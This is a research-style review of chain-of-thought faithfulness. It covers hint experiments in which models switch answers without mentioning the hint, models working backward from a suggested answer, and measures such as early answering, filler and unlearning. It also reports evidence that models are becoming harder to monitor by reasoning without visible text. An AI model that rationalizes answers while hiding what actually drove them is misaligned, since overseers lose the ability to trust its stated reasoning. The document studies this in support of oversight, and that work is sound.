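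The best evidence that an answer was settled early comes from the model's activations, from which Boppana and colleagues could read the answer. People who see only the text have to guess whether this happened. In the dataset by Shen and colleagues, experts judged that about 42% of the unfaithful chains were written to justify a predetermined answer.

Early answers and other kinds of unfaithfulness tend to occur on different questions. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought mostly when they already strongly favoured one option. Other kinds of unfaithfulness were more common when the initial preference was weak. This may be because a confident model relies little on the written reasoning, while an uncertain one is easier to sway.

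### Biased prompts

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions from 13 reasoning tasks and added a feature to the prompts that favoured a particular answer. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models often wrote arguments for the wrong answers without mentioning the feature that had influenced them.

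The forum essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the logic of this design. In the simplest picture, the question determines the written reasoning, and the reasoning determines the answer. That picture is wrong if a biasing feature changes the answer but never appears in the reasoning. The essay also raises the question of why anyone would expect language models to fit that picture.

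The models in the experiment may still have relied on their own text. A suggested answer could lead a model to write a bad argument, and the final answer could then follow from that argument. The written steps would affect the answer but omit the reason the model wrote them. Whether the answer depends on the steps is a separate question, which researchers test by cutting the chain short or corrupting it.

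### Hints that change the answer

Both models in that study are now obsolete, and neither had the training in extended reasoning that later models received. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models with six types of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

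Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open models:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. If the answer changes to that option, Young counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the chain of thought and decides whether it openly relies on the hint.

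The 498 questions came from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. Five of the hints were text, and they changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young also ran a second classifier, which searched for keywords and passed the remaining chains to a panel of three judge models.

| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged, Sonnet 4 judge (%) | Acknowledged, second classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
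| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7 | 82.6 |

Acknowledgment rates, as scored by the Sonnet judge, ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of active parameters explained little of the variation (R² = 0.07).

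Acknowledgment rates also depend heavily on the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the second classifier, at 98.9%, but seventh under the Sonnet judge, at 68.3%. A keyword search counts a passing mention of the professor, whereas the Sonnet judge had to decide whether the argument relied on the professor's opinion. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% under the Sonnet judge, almost twice the figure from Chen, Benton and colleagues. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and looser criteria explain the difference. An acknowledgment rate is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the hint and the judge's instructions.

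The comparison also uses only one run with the hint and one without. If a model switched to the hinted option for another reason, it would be wrongly counted as having followed the hint without mentioning it. These errors would distort the results most for hints that seldom change the model's answer, like the claim about its earlier answer.

The measured rate of acknowledgment also depends heavily on which text is read. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking sections and 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but final responses are often short summaries that leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, someone who labels only the steps in the final response will miss most of the acknowledgments.

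The hints in this experiment all pointed to wrong answers. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1 and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this holds more widely, models are least likely to mention a hint when it leads to the right answer, which is also when neither an answer check nor a step check would find an error.

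### Contradictory answers without a hint

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions with no added hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that differed only in the order of the two things compared, so exactly one question in each pair had the answer "yes". They collected ten responses to each question from 15 leading models of the time and one pretrained baseline.

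In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and then whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The model correctly answered "no" to the first question in 198 of 200 responses. In the example shown, it explained that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere. It wrongly answered "no" to the reversed question in 126 of 200 responses. In the example shown for that question, it dropped the argument about hemispheres and wrote that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places so far apart.

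The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
- The question with lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.5% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 1.84% without extended thinking and 0.04%, or two pairs, with it. GPT-4o-mini's rate hardly changed with sampling temperature. For the eight models with the lowest rates, the researchers repeated the test with 100 responses per question, and on average 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified. About a quarter of those models' flagged pairs may therefore have been flagged by chance.

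Arcuschin and colleagues call this pattern implicit post-hoc rationalization, but they acknowledge that reordering a question may instead change which facts the model recalls, and so change its answer without any attempt to justify a conclusion. As evidence against this explanation, they report that models sometimes kept their facts fixed for one version of a question but altered them for the other, for example by giving a film a different release date. The researchers could also partly predict the bias from the model's activations before the reasoning began. Neither result rules out that recall plays a part.

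The same study found "unfaithful illogical shortcuts" on hard mathematics problems. A model guessed a conclusion, used a clearly illogical step to make it look proved, and did not mention the gap. In a separate run, the same model classified that step as illogical. A step checker can catch such a shortcut because it leaves an invalid step in the text.

### Tracing a backward calculation

All of these experiments infer the computation from patterns in the answers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic examined it more directly in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of units called features, which respond to recognisable things such as a number or an operation. They then graphed which features influenced which others in producing a given output token, a method called circuit tracing.

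One prompt asked the model for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down to a whole number. The model has no practical way to calculate that cosine without a tool. When the prompt gave no hint, the model wrote down a value anyway, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. When the prompt added that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4, the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. The graph contained a path from the user's 4 to the 0.8. The network had worked backward from the suggested answer, using the coming multiplication by 5, to a cosine value that would produce it.

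On an easier problem, the graph showed that the network did compute the square root of 0.64, matching its written reasoning. The same model can therefore perform the calculation it writes out in one case and work backwards in another, while writing in the same style.

The backward calculation left a false step in the text. In radians, the cosine is about 0.755, which makes the correct final answer 3, so anyone with a calculator could reject the 0.8. If the user's suggested answer had been correct, the number chosen to fit it could have been correct too.

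This evidence comes from one older model and a few prompts. The substitute network only approximates the original, and the researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Tasks that require written steps

The usual hints are so easy to use that a model can read "the answer is (A)" and choose (A) without writing anything about it. The omission may therefore be weak evidence about more difficult reasoning. The evaluation group METR makes this argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad for memory and planning, and expects the text to be most informative when the model needs the scratchpad. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues similarly distinguish text that rationalizes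 an answer from text that does part of the computation.

METR tested this by making clues harder to decode. One clue, in a note about a code change, gave the expected answer as the number of characters in a Latin sentence plus 4,002, so the model had to count 54 characters and add them to get 4,056. The researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and estimated how much probability the model gave to each clue's answer when it had to decode the clue without writing. They classed a clue as requiring a chain of thought if this probability was 1% or less, and as trivial if it was 99% or more. The three hints they reused from Anthropic's earlier tests were trivial for every model they tried.

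The clues accompanied mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts without a clue. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so a lucky guess was unlikely. When the model got a problem right with a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

Of the 21,272 runs in which the clue required a chain of thought, only three plausibly had text that neither showed the main steps of decoding the clue nor mentioned using it. The researchers suspect that even these may be labelling errors.

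This result depends on a lenient definition of faithfulness. METR counts a chain as faithful if it shows every major step, even if it misstates where the information came from. For example, a chain would count as faithful if the model claimed to have seen the calculation in a dream but worked through it correctly. Under a stricter definition, which requires the text to acknowledge the clue, models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. The researchers also used an unnatural prompt to make models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. They concede that this prompt may have made the models mention the clues more often.

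A reader could often tell that something was missing from the reasoning even when the text never mentioned a clue. METR gave another model, o3, the problem and the solver's reasoning and answer, but not the clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and 96.2% of those that had not. When the clues were trivial, it still recognised 99% of the runs that used them, on average. The problems were too hard for the solver to solve without a clue, so its text probably lacked a convincing derivation. A model that could solve a problem without the clue could write a complete derivation while still relying on the clue, which would presumably be harder to detect.

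*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that some chains of thought counted as unfaithful in hint tests are only incomplete. A chain that omits one influence on the answer may still describe the others accurately.

### Harder problems without visible working

Whether a task requires written steps depends on the model. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

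One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. Difficulty was the estimated time a student strong at competition mathematics would need. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the test solved problems that would take about six. The AIME competition allows three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each.

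Better pretraining appears to be one cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts ordinary text more accurately. Lowering perplexity is a main aim of pretraining, so this ability is likely to keep growing as models improve. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence of this correlation.

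Some architectural changes also help models reason without text. draganover cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. In the formula from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, running all the layers k times is equivalent to multiplying the layer count L by k, so four passes would roughly quadruple the opaque serial depth. In a fully recurrent network, the depth can grow in proportion to the length of the text.

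Models also have some control over what they write in their reasoning, and OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control.

These findings weaken METR's reassurance but do not refute its argument that written steps should still be informative when a model needs them. METR classified its clues using models from 2025, and a clue that required a chain of thought for those models may be trivial for a model that can do 40 minutes' worth of competition mathematics without one. Developers would have to repeat the classification for each new model.

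### What a step label certifies

A labeller sees only the text, so a correct label shows whether the written argument is valid, not what role it played in producing the answer. That is enough for some purposes, such as checking a proof. But the argument's role matters when someone uses the label as evidence about the model, for example to predict whether it will solve the next problem the same way.

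Step labels can reveal a fault when an unmentioned hint points to a wrong answer, as in Young's experiment. To reach that answer, the model must write a false step, leave a gap or contradict its own argument, so a careful labeller can reject the solution without knowing about the hint. If the hint points to the right answer, every step can be valid, so step labels may not reveal a fault.

The questions about the river and the salt flat show the same problem in prompts that contain no hint. The argument about hemispheres is sound, and a labeller who saw only that response would rightly accept every step. The evidence that something else influenced the answer appears only when someone reverses the question, so developers can't find it by labelling solutions one at a time, as they normally do.

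A negative label on a written step also doesn't necessarily identify an error in the model's computation. For example, a model might write "15% of 80 is 14" and then subtract 12, the correct discount. The label "wrong" is accurate for the written line, but the network may have had the correct discount all along.

As problems get harder, a model's written steps become more informative about its computation, but the labels on those steps become less reliable. People can usually agree on whether a step in a grade-school problem is valid, but a current model may not need to write the step at all. The model is more likely to depend on what it writes when solving the hardest olympiad problems, but even experts often disagree about where the first error is, as they did when labeling ProcessBench.

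## Testing whether an answer depends on the written steps

Chains A and D of the jacket example have the same words, so a developer can tell them apart only by running the model that wrote them. The usual method is to change the written reasoning, have the model answer again, and see whether its answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four versions of this test, and many later measures build on them.

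### Cutting, corrupting, rewording and replacing the text

Applied to the jacket problem, the four tests might look like this:

| Test | What the model reads after the question | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 15% of 80 is 12. 80 − 12 = 68. | An answer other than 74.80 shows dependence |
| Adding a mistake | 15% of 80 is 14. (The model writes the rest.) | An answer based on the 14, such as 72.60, shows dependence |
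| Paraphrasing | A discount of 15% takes 12 off the 80. (The model writes the rest.) | An answer other than 74.80 shows dependence on the exact wording |
| Filler | A row of dots as long as the chain | An answer other than 74.80 shows dependence on the content |

In early answering, the model sees only the opening of its chain and has to answer immediately. If it still gives 74.80, it may have settled on the answer earlier, or it may have done the remaining steps silently. After the third line, only 68 + 6.80 is left, which most models can add without writing it out. A changed answer is also ambiguous. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) note in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* that a truncated explanation may be incomplete or nonsensical, so the answer may change only because the text is unlike what the model normally sees.

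In the second test, another model inserts an error and the tested model continues from there. A strong model may notice the 14, correct it to 12 and reach 74.80. The answer then counts as independent of the text, even though the model had to use the line to correct it. The opposite mistake is also possible. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, warn that a model may follow an inserted error instead of the reasoning it would otherwise have used.

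Paraphrasing the steps tests for a different fault, in which the wording carries information a reader would miss. If only the content of the steps matters, the answer should stay the same. A changed answer suggests this fault, unless the paraphraser changed the meaning by accident. An unchanged answer doesn't show that the answer depends on the content, because chain D would also pass.

Replacing the chain with filler, such as a row of dots, gives the model the same number of tokens to compute over but removes the content. If the answer stays the same, the model needed either no chain or only the extra computation. If the answer changes, the content probably mattered, although the dots are also an unusual input and could themselves have changed the answer. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) uses a more natural replacement,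 a chain of the same length from an unrelated task.

In the 2023 experiments, models relied heavily on the text in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. The early-answering and added-mistakes tests gave largely similar results. Models depended on the text most in AQuA, which contains mathematics word problems, and LogiQA, which contains logic questions. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the models relied more on what they wrote in these tasks because they could not do them well without writing. Larger models depended less on their text in most tasks. The models tested are now long obsolete, and newer ones can solve much harder problems without writing, so their answers to easy questions are even more likely to stay the same when the text is changed.

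### Making the model unlearn a step

Deleting a sentence from the text leaves the knowledge behind it in the model's weights, and the model may reconstruct what is missing. Tutek and colleagues therefore change the weights:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question directly, then writes a chain of thought and answers again. The researchers keep the question only if the two answers match.
2. They split the chain into sentences and choose one.
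3. They train a copy of the model to make the content words of that sentence less likely. The training changes only one matrix in each layer, in a part of the network that earlier work had linked to stored facts.
4. They check that the sentence has become less likely, that answers to 20 other questions have mostly stayed the same, and that general ability has not dropped.
5. The altered copy answers the original question without writing anything. If its answer differs from the original one, the step counts as faithful.

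The researchers repeat steps 2 to 5 for each sentence, with a fresh copy each time. They count the whole chain as faithful if at least one step is. A softer score measures how much probability the original answer lost.

Across four small models and four sets of questions, between 22% and 71% of chains counted as faithful under the unlearning test. This was more than under the inserted-mistakes test in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. For LLaMA-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, 39.6% of chains counted as faithful under unlearning and 16.2% under inserted mistakes. For Phi-3 on StrategyQA, the share was lower under unlearning, at 22.2% compared with 49.7%.

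Unlearning a step can also change an answer by accident, and the "any step" rule counts a chain as faithful if this happens at any of its steps. In the ARC-Challenge run, unlearning a step changed about 1.7% of the answers to other questions. At five steps per chain, roughly the average in this work, independent accidents would make 1 − 0.983⁵ ≈ 8% of chains count as faithful, well below the measured 39.6%. For the Mistral model on sports questions, the same calculation gives 23%, compared with a measured 45.3%, so accidents could explain a large part of that result. This estimate is too high, however, because some of the other sports questions need the same knowledge as the unlearned step.

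Tutek and colleagues give three possible explanations for an answer that stays the same after unlearning: the unlearning failed to remove the relevant knowledge, the model had another valid way to reach the answer, or the chain is unfaithful. They therefore treat their percentages as lower bounds.

The unlearning test also measures something different from the four tests above. It takes the final answer from a model that writes no steps, so it shows whether the network uses the knowledge a step expresses, not whether the answer depends on the written text. Chain D could count as faithful under this test, because if the network had calculated 15% of 80 without writing it down, unlearning that line could change the answer it gives without written steps, even though the written line had no effect. Step 1 also removes every question for which writing changes the model's answer, which are the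 questions where a model is most likely to need its chain. The researchers used questions about facts because arithmetic is harder to unlearn, so the method may not work on the jacket problem.

### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turn early answering into a score. Let q be the question, t₁, …, t_T the tokens of the chain and y the model's final answer, right or wrong. They cut the chain after each token, force an answer, and record the probability of y:

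pₖ = p(y | q, t₁…tₖ).

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is the average distance between these probabilities and the one after the full chain:

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Each probability stands for a two-way distribution, in which the model gives either y or some other answer. With m = (a + b)/2,

JS(a, b) = ½ KL(a ‖ m) + ½ KL(b ‖ m).

The divergence is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and reaches its maximum of log 2, about 0.69 nats, when one is 0 and the other is 1.

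The table works this out for chains A and D with invented probabilities, cutting after each step instead of each token.

| Cut after | Chain A, probability of 74.80 | Divergence | Chain D, probability of 74.80 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.05 | 0.544 | 0.97 | 0.0005 |
| Step 2 | 0.05 | 0.544 | 0.97 | 0.0005 |
| Step 3 | 0.60 | 0.128 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Step 4 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
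| Average (CIR) | | 0.304 | | 0.0003 |

CIR gives chains A and D different scores even though their words are identical. A model that reads the same prompt and text assigns the same probabilities each time, so the two chains must come from different models or different prompts, such as one prompt with a suggested answer and one without. A CIR score therefore applies to a particular combination of text, model and prompt.

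The average has two weaknesses. First, it falls if the model keeps checking after it has found the answer. If chain A continued with 12 lines of checks, all with a probability of 0.98, its score would drop from 0.304 to 0.076, although the first four lines would matter as much as before. Long chains from reasoning models often contain such checks.

The second weakness concerns chain B, which opens with "The answer is 74.80". A step-by-step score would first measure the probability of the answer after that line, when it is already high, so the score would be near zero even if the model had depended on the line completely. Cutting after every token reduces this problem, but it is simpler to also measure the probability before the chain begins. If the probability is 0.05 before the chain (p₀) and 0.98 after the first line (p₁), the first line accounts for the increase.

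Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) concerns the reader instead of the writer. Yu and colleagues delete every exact copy of the answer from the chain, which leaves t′. A strong verifier model then predicts the answer twice, once from the question and t′ and once from t′ alone:

SR = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise.

A score of 1 means that the verifier didn't need the question. A low average over many chains is good evidence that the reasoning is vague, but a high average is weaker evidence that it isn't, and Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive. All four jacket chains would probably score 1, because their last calculations still determine the answer. A chain that only repeats the question could also score 1, since the verifier could solve the problem from the repetition. A stricter version, SR−, also removes paraphrases of the question. Neither version can distinguish chain A from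 chain D, because both versions use only the text and a fixed verifier.

### Checking the tests against known cases

Nobody can look up the true reason for a model's answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) and *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) state that there is no gold measure of faithfulness and treat the existing measures as proxies. Researchers can still build cases in which they control the reason and test whether a measure identifies it.

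Zaman and Srivastava tested measures of faithfulness by changing the facts a model relies on. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they edited one model to treat her as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no", but for different reasons. A good measure should give the first model a higher score for the explanation that mentions a researcher than for the one that mentions a lawyer. A measure's diagnosticity is the share of explanation pairs it ranks correctly, and random guessing would score 0.50. In the main experiments, the researchers put the new facts in the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves.

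| Test | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Multi-step questions, Qwen | Multi-step questions, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Filler | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.510 | 0.535 |

On one task, the filler test did best of all the tests with one model and worst with the other. Paraphrasing was the most consistent test. It scored above 0.50 for both models on all four tasks, but was significantly better than chance in only five of those eight cases. No test was significantly better than chance on the multi-step questions, which are the closest to a chain of thought.

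These scores use the change in the answer's probability. When Zaman and Srivastava recorded only whether the answer changed, the scores fell sharply, for example from 0.824 to 0.008 for filler. Much of this drop must come from ties, because a yes-or-no measure often gives both explanations the same result, and the researchers count a tie as a failure. The drop is still a good reason to record probabilities.

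The edits did not always work. On a third task, about analogies between cities and countries, the explanation that should have suited the edited model was the more probable of the two in fewer than half of the pairs, so low scores there may reflect failed edits. On fact-checking, the edits almost always worked, so failed edits do not explain the differences between Qwen and Gemma on that task.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, to have known faults. One copy wrote its reasoning in a code, another wrote reasoning about an unrelated task, and a third wrote its reasoning with the answer already in the prompt. Their three measures compare the answer's probability given the original chain with its probability given no chain, a paraphrased chain or an irrelevant one. They report that the measures together identified and distinguished the faults, and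 that signs of the faults appeared at different rates during training.

The measure for the first comparison, Necessity, is

Nec = (log p − log p₀) / (−log p − log p₀),

where p is the probability with the chain and p₀ the probability without it. For chain A, with p = 0.98 and p₀ = 0.05, it is 0.99. But if p is 0.999 and p₀ is 0.97, it is still 0.94, although the model was almost sure of the answer before it wrote anything. CIR would be below 0.01 in that case if the probability stayed between these two values throughout. The two measures can thus disagree about the same chain because of how they scale a small difference.

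Unfaithfulness that researchers induce may also differ from unfaithfulness that arises by itself. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' activations to recognise chains written to justify a given answer. The classifiers did well on these chains but did not recognise the ones that human experts had labelled unfaithful. Classifiers trained instead on cases where a model had switched its answer to match a hint without mentioning it transferred partly to the expert-labelled chains, for one of two models. A good test must therefore succeed on purpose-built cases, but that success doesn't show that it will detect unfaithfulness that arises by itself.

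### Labels for single chains

In FaithCoT-Bench, the dataset by Shen and colleagues, experts labeled individual chains, so researchers can test whether a detector identifies the ones the experts called unfaithful. The chains come from four models answering four sets of questions, on logic, mathematics, common misconceptions and biology.

After discussion, the experts agreed closely, with a kappa between 0.81 and 0.97, and they discarded the cases they could not settle. But their agreement about the text does not show that the criteria match the model's computation, which Shen and colleagues call unobservable. *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses FaithCoT-Bench only for "observable faithfulness", which requires the text to be logical, grounded in evidence and consistent with the answer.

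Shen and colleagues compared eleven detectors with the experts' labels. A language model that judged the whole chain usually did best, with F1 scores from 41.6 to 79.2 depending on the questions and which model wrote the chain. The detector that added mistakes to the written steps scored 66.7 for one model on mathematics problems, where each step depends closely on the last, but only 15.4 for another model on biology questions.

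Angdembay and colleagues looked more closely at a later release with 1,303 labelled chains. They measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen unfaithful chain than to a randomly chosen faithful one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.50.

| Detector | All chains | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call every wrong answer unfaithful | 0.696 | – | – |
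| Step removal | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

The figures for step removal and for wrong answers overall come from the 633 chains with complete data. The figures for the judge come from all 1,303 chains.

The score in the first row is high because 69% of the unfaithful chains in this release ended in a wrong answer, compared with only about 52% in the version Shen and colleagues described. A detector can do fairly well on this set by recognising wrong answers, without detecting unfaithfulness.

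Step removal deletes one step at a time and averages the change in the answer's probability. A large change is meant to indicate a faithful chain, but in these data it more often indicated an unfaithful one. Among chains with correct answers, the average change was 0.230 for those the experts considered faithful and 0.405 for those they considered rationalizations. Angdembay and colleagues explain that a model that can solve a problem can also recover from a missing step, whereas a rationalization supports its answer only if it is complete.

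They conclude that step removal measures how much the answer depends on the text, not faithfulness as people judge it. The data fit this reading, but they don't show that the experts were right and the test wrong. A chain can describe a sound solution that the model did not need to write down. In that case, an expert would call the chain faithful, step removal would show no dependence, and both results would be valid.

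The researchers repeated the comparison without human labels. They compared chains whose answers had changed from wrong to right after an unmentioned hint with chains for problems the model had solved alone. Step removal again did worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.389 and 0.251 for two models. As the researchers acknowledge, the design partly produces this result, because a model that can solve a problem alone should be less sensitive to deletions. The labels are also noisy. One of the two models solved 59% of its "hinted" problems on a fresh attempt without the hint, so the hint may not have caused every change. The classifiers Young used disagreed about whether chains mentioned a hint, so that judgment is uncertain too.

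### Why a judge of the text cannot settle the matter

Shen and colleagues define a detector as a function of a question and a chain, so every such detector mislabels either chain A or chain D. A stronger judge model, a better prompt or more annotators would not change this. To distinguish the two chains, a test must also take the model as an input, as CIR does.

A judge can still identify chains worth examining further. A gap in the argument, or a conclusion that comes before its reasons, is some evidence that the model reached the answer another way. But the judge's 0.830 measures agreement with experts who read the same text and would also accept a chain like D.

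### A sampling plan for a process supervision dataset

A developer cannot run these tests on hundreds of thousands of chains and does not need to. A sample can show how often the answers in a dataset depended on the written steps:

1. **Choose 400 chains, each for a different problem.** Divide the problems into those the writing model can usually solve without writing and those it cannot, and divide the chains by whether the final answer is correct. With 100 chains in each of the four groups, the margin of error for a percentage is at most about ten points. The chains with correct answers should include many whose steps all have positive labels, because no other check gives a reason to doubt them.
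2. **Test the model that wrote the chains.** Use the same version of the model and the full original prompt, including any hint or gold answer that the developer later deleted. Without the hint, the model might need the text to reach an answer that it originally took from the prompt, and a rationalization would look necessary.
3. **Measure the answer's probability before the chain and after each tenth of it.** If a model does not return probabilities, force an answer 20 times at each point and count how often the original answer appears. Keep the whole curve as well as the average, because the curve shows whether a low score comes from an early answer or from long checking at the end.
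4. **Insert an error in one copy of each chain and paraphrase the same step in another.** If the errors change 60% of the answers and the paraphrases change 10%, the difference of 50 points is a better estimate of dependence than the 60%. Count the continuations that openly correct the error separately.
5. **Report the groups separately.** Call an answer dependent on its text if cutting and corrupting the chain both change it. If neither does, the chain may still describe the computation accurately, so "no dependence found" is a safer label than "unfaithful". To estimate a figure for the whole dataset, weight each group by its share of the dataset.

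The sample provides little evidence of whether a model that later trains on these chains will depend on their steps. If a small model needed all four lines to find the price of the jacket, a larger student might still compute the total before writing the first line. The same text would then be chain A for the writer and chain D for the student. A weaker student might instead need steps that the writer did not. Step labels carry over between models because they describe the text, but dependence on the steps does not.

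A student can learn to reproduce a chain without using it to reach its answer, and Yu and colleagues found that CIR and SR can rise or fall as training continues. When deployed, the student also writes its own chains, which are not in the dataset. The developer should therefore repeat the test on the student's own chains for new problems, before training and at several points during it. If the answers were already nearly certain before the student wrote anything, the developer needs harder problems to find out whether the student uses its written steps.

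## Using step scores as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and an update to the weights makes the higher-scoring text more likely. If a PRM supplies the scores, chains A and D of the jacket example earn the same reward because their words are identical. The update changes the weights that produce both the text and the answer, but any computation that produces correct-looking text earns a high reward.

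### From a score to an update

In GRPO, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and solution i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where rᵢ is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the tokens of solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens of the others less likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and only chain C, whose two errors cancel, reaches $74.80 in a group of four. Its advantage is (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73. Every token in it gets this value, including those in the wrong line "15% of 80 is 14".

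A PRM can give each step its own reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the logarithm of the step score:

rₜ = log q(step t is correct | x, s₁…sₜ).

If the four jacket steps score 0.99, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.97, the rewards are −0.01, −0.02, −0.51 and −0.03, so the doubtful tax step accounts for most of the penalty. The rewards add up to −0.57, which is the logarithm of the product of the four scores. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so an extra step can't raise the total. Unless something else rewards reaching an answer, a very short solution is the safest way to avoid a large penalty.

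### Rewards for the answer alone

Yu and colleagues trained small models, mainly Qwen2.5-3B, with final-answer rewards on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically graded puzzles and problems. Accuracy improved, but causal importance (how much the answer depends on the written chain) fell on 19 tasks, and sufficiency (whether the answer can be determined from the chain without the question) fell on 17. After training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model's answer was largely fixed before it wrote anything.

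To find out whether the reasoning helped, the researchers also trained the model to answer each question directly, without reasoning first. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model that reasoned was on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than the one that answered directly. On tasks where either measure had ended high, it was 18 points more accurate. So on the first group of tasks, the reward had improved a computation that did not need the written reasoning.

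The text often became vaguer on such tasks. In one that required a series of changes to a matrix, accuracy rose while the chains shrank to general plans that omitted the intermediate matrices. But in a geometry task, the model learned to write out slopes and line equations, and both measures rose. Across all 40 tasks, the measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, and they seldom recovered on tasks where they started low.

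*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding only the final answer leads models to find answers by shortcuts on science benchmarks. If a model is rewarded only for matching the correct answer, guessing and then checking the guess earns more reward than giving up, and the reward is the same whether the model derived the answer or searched for it. The paper suggests penalising the process as well, but leaves the training experiment to future work.

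### Two remedies

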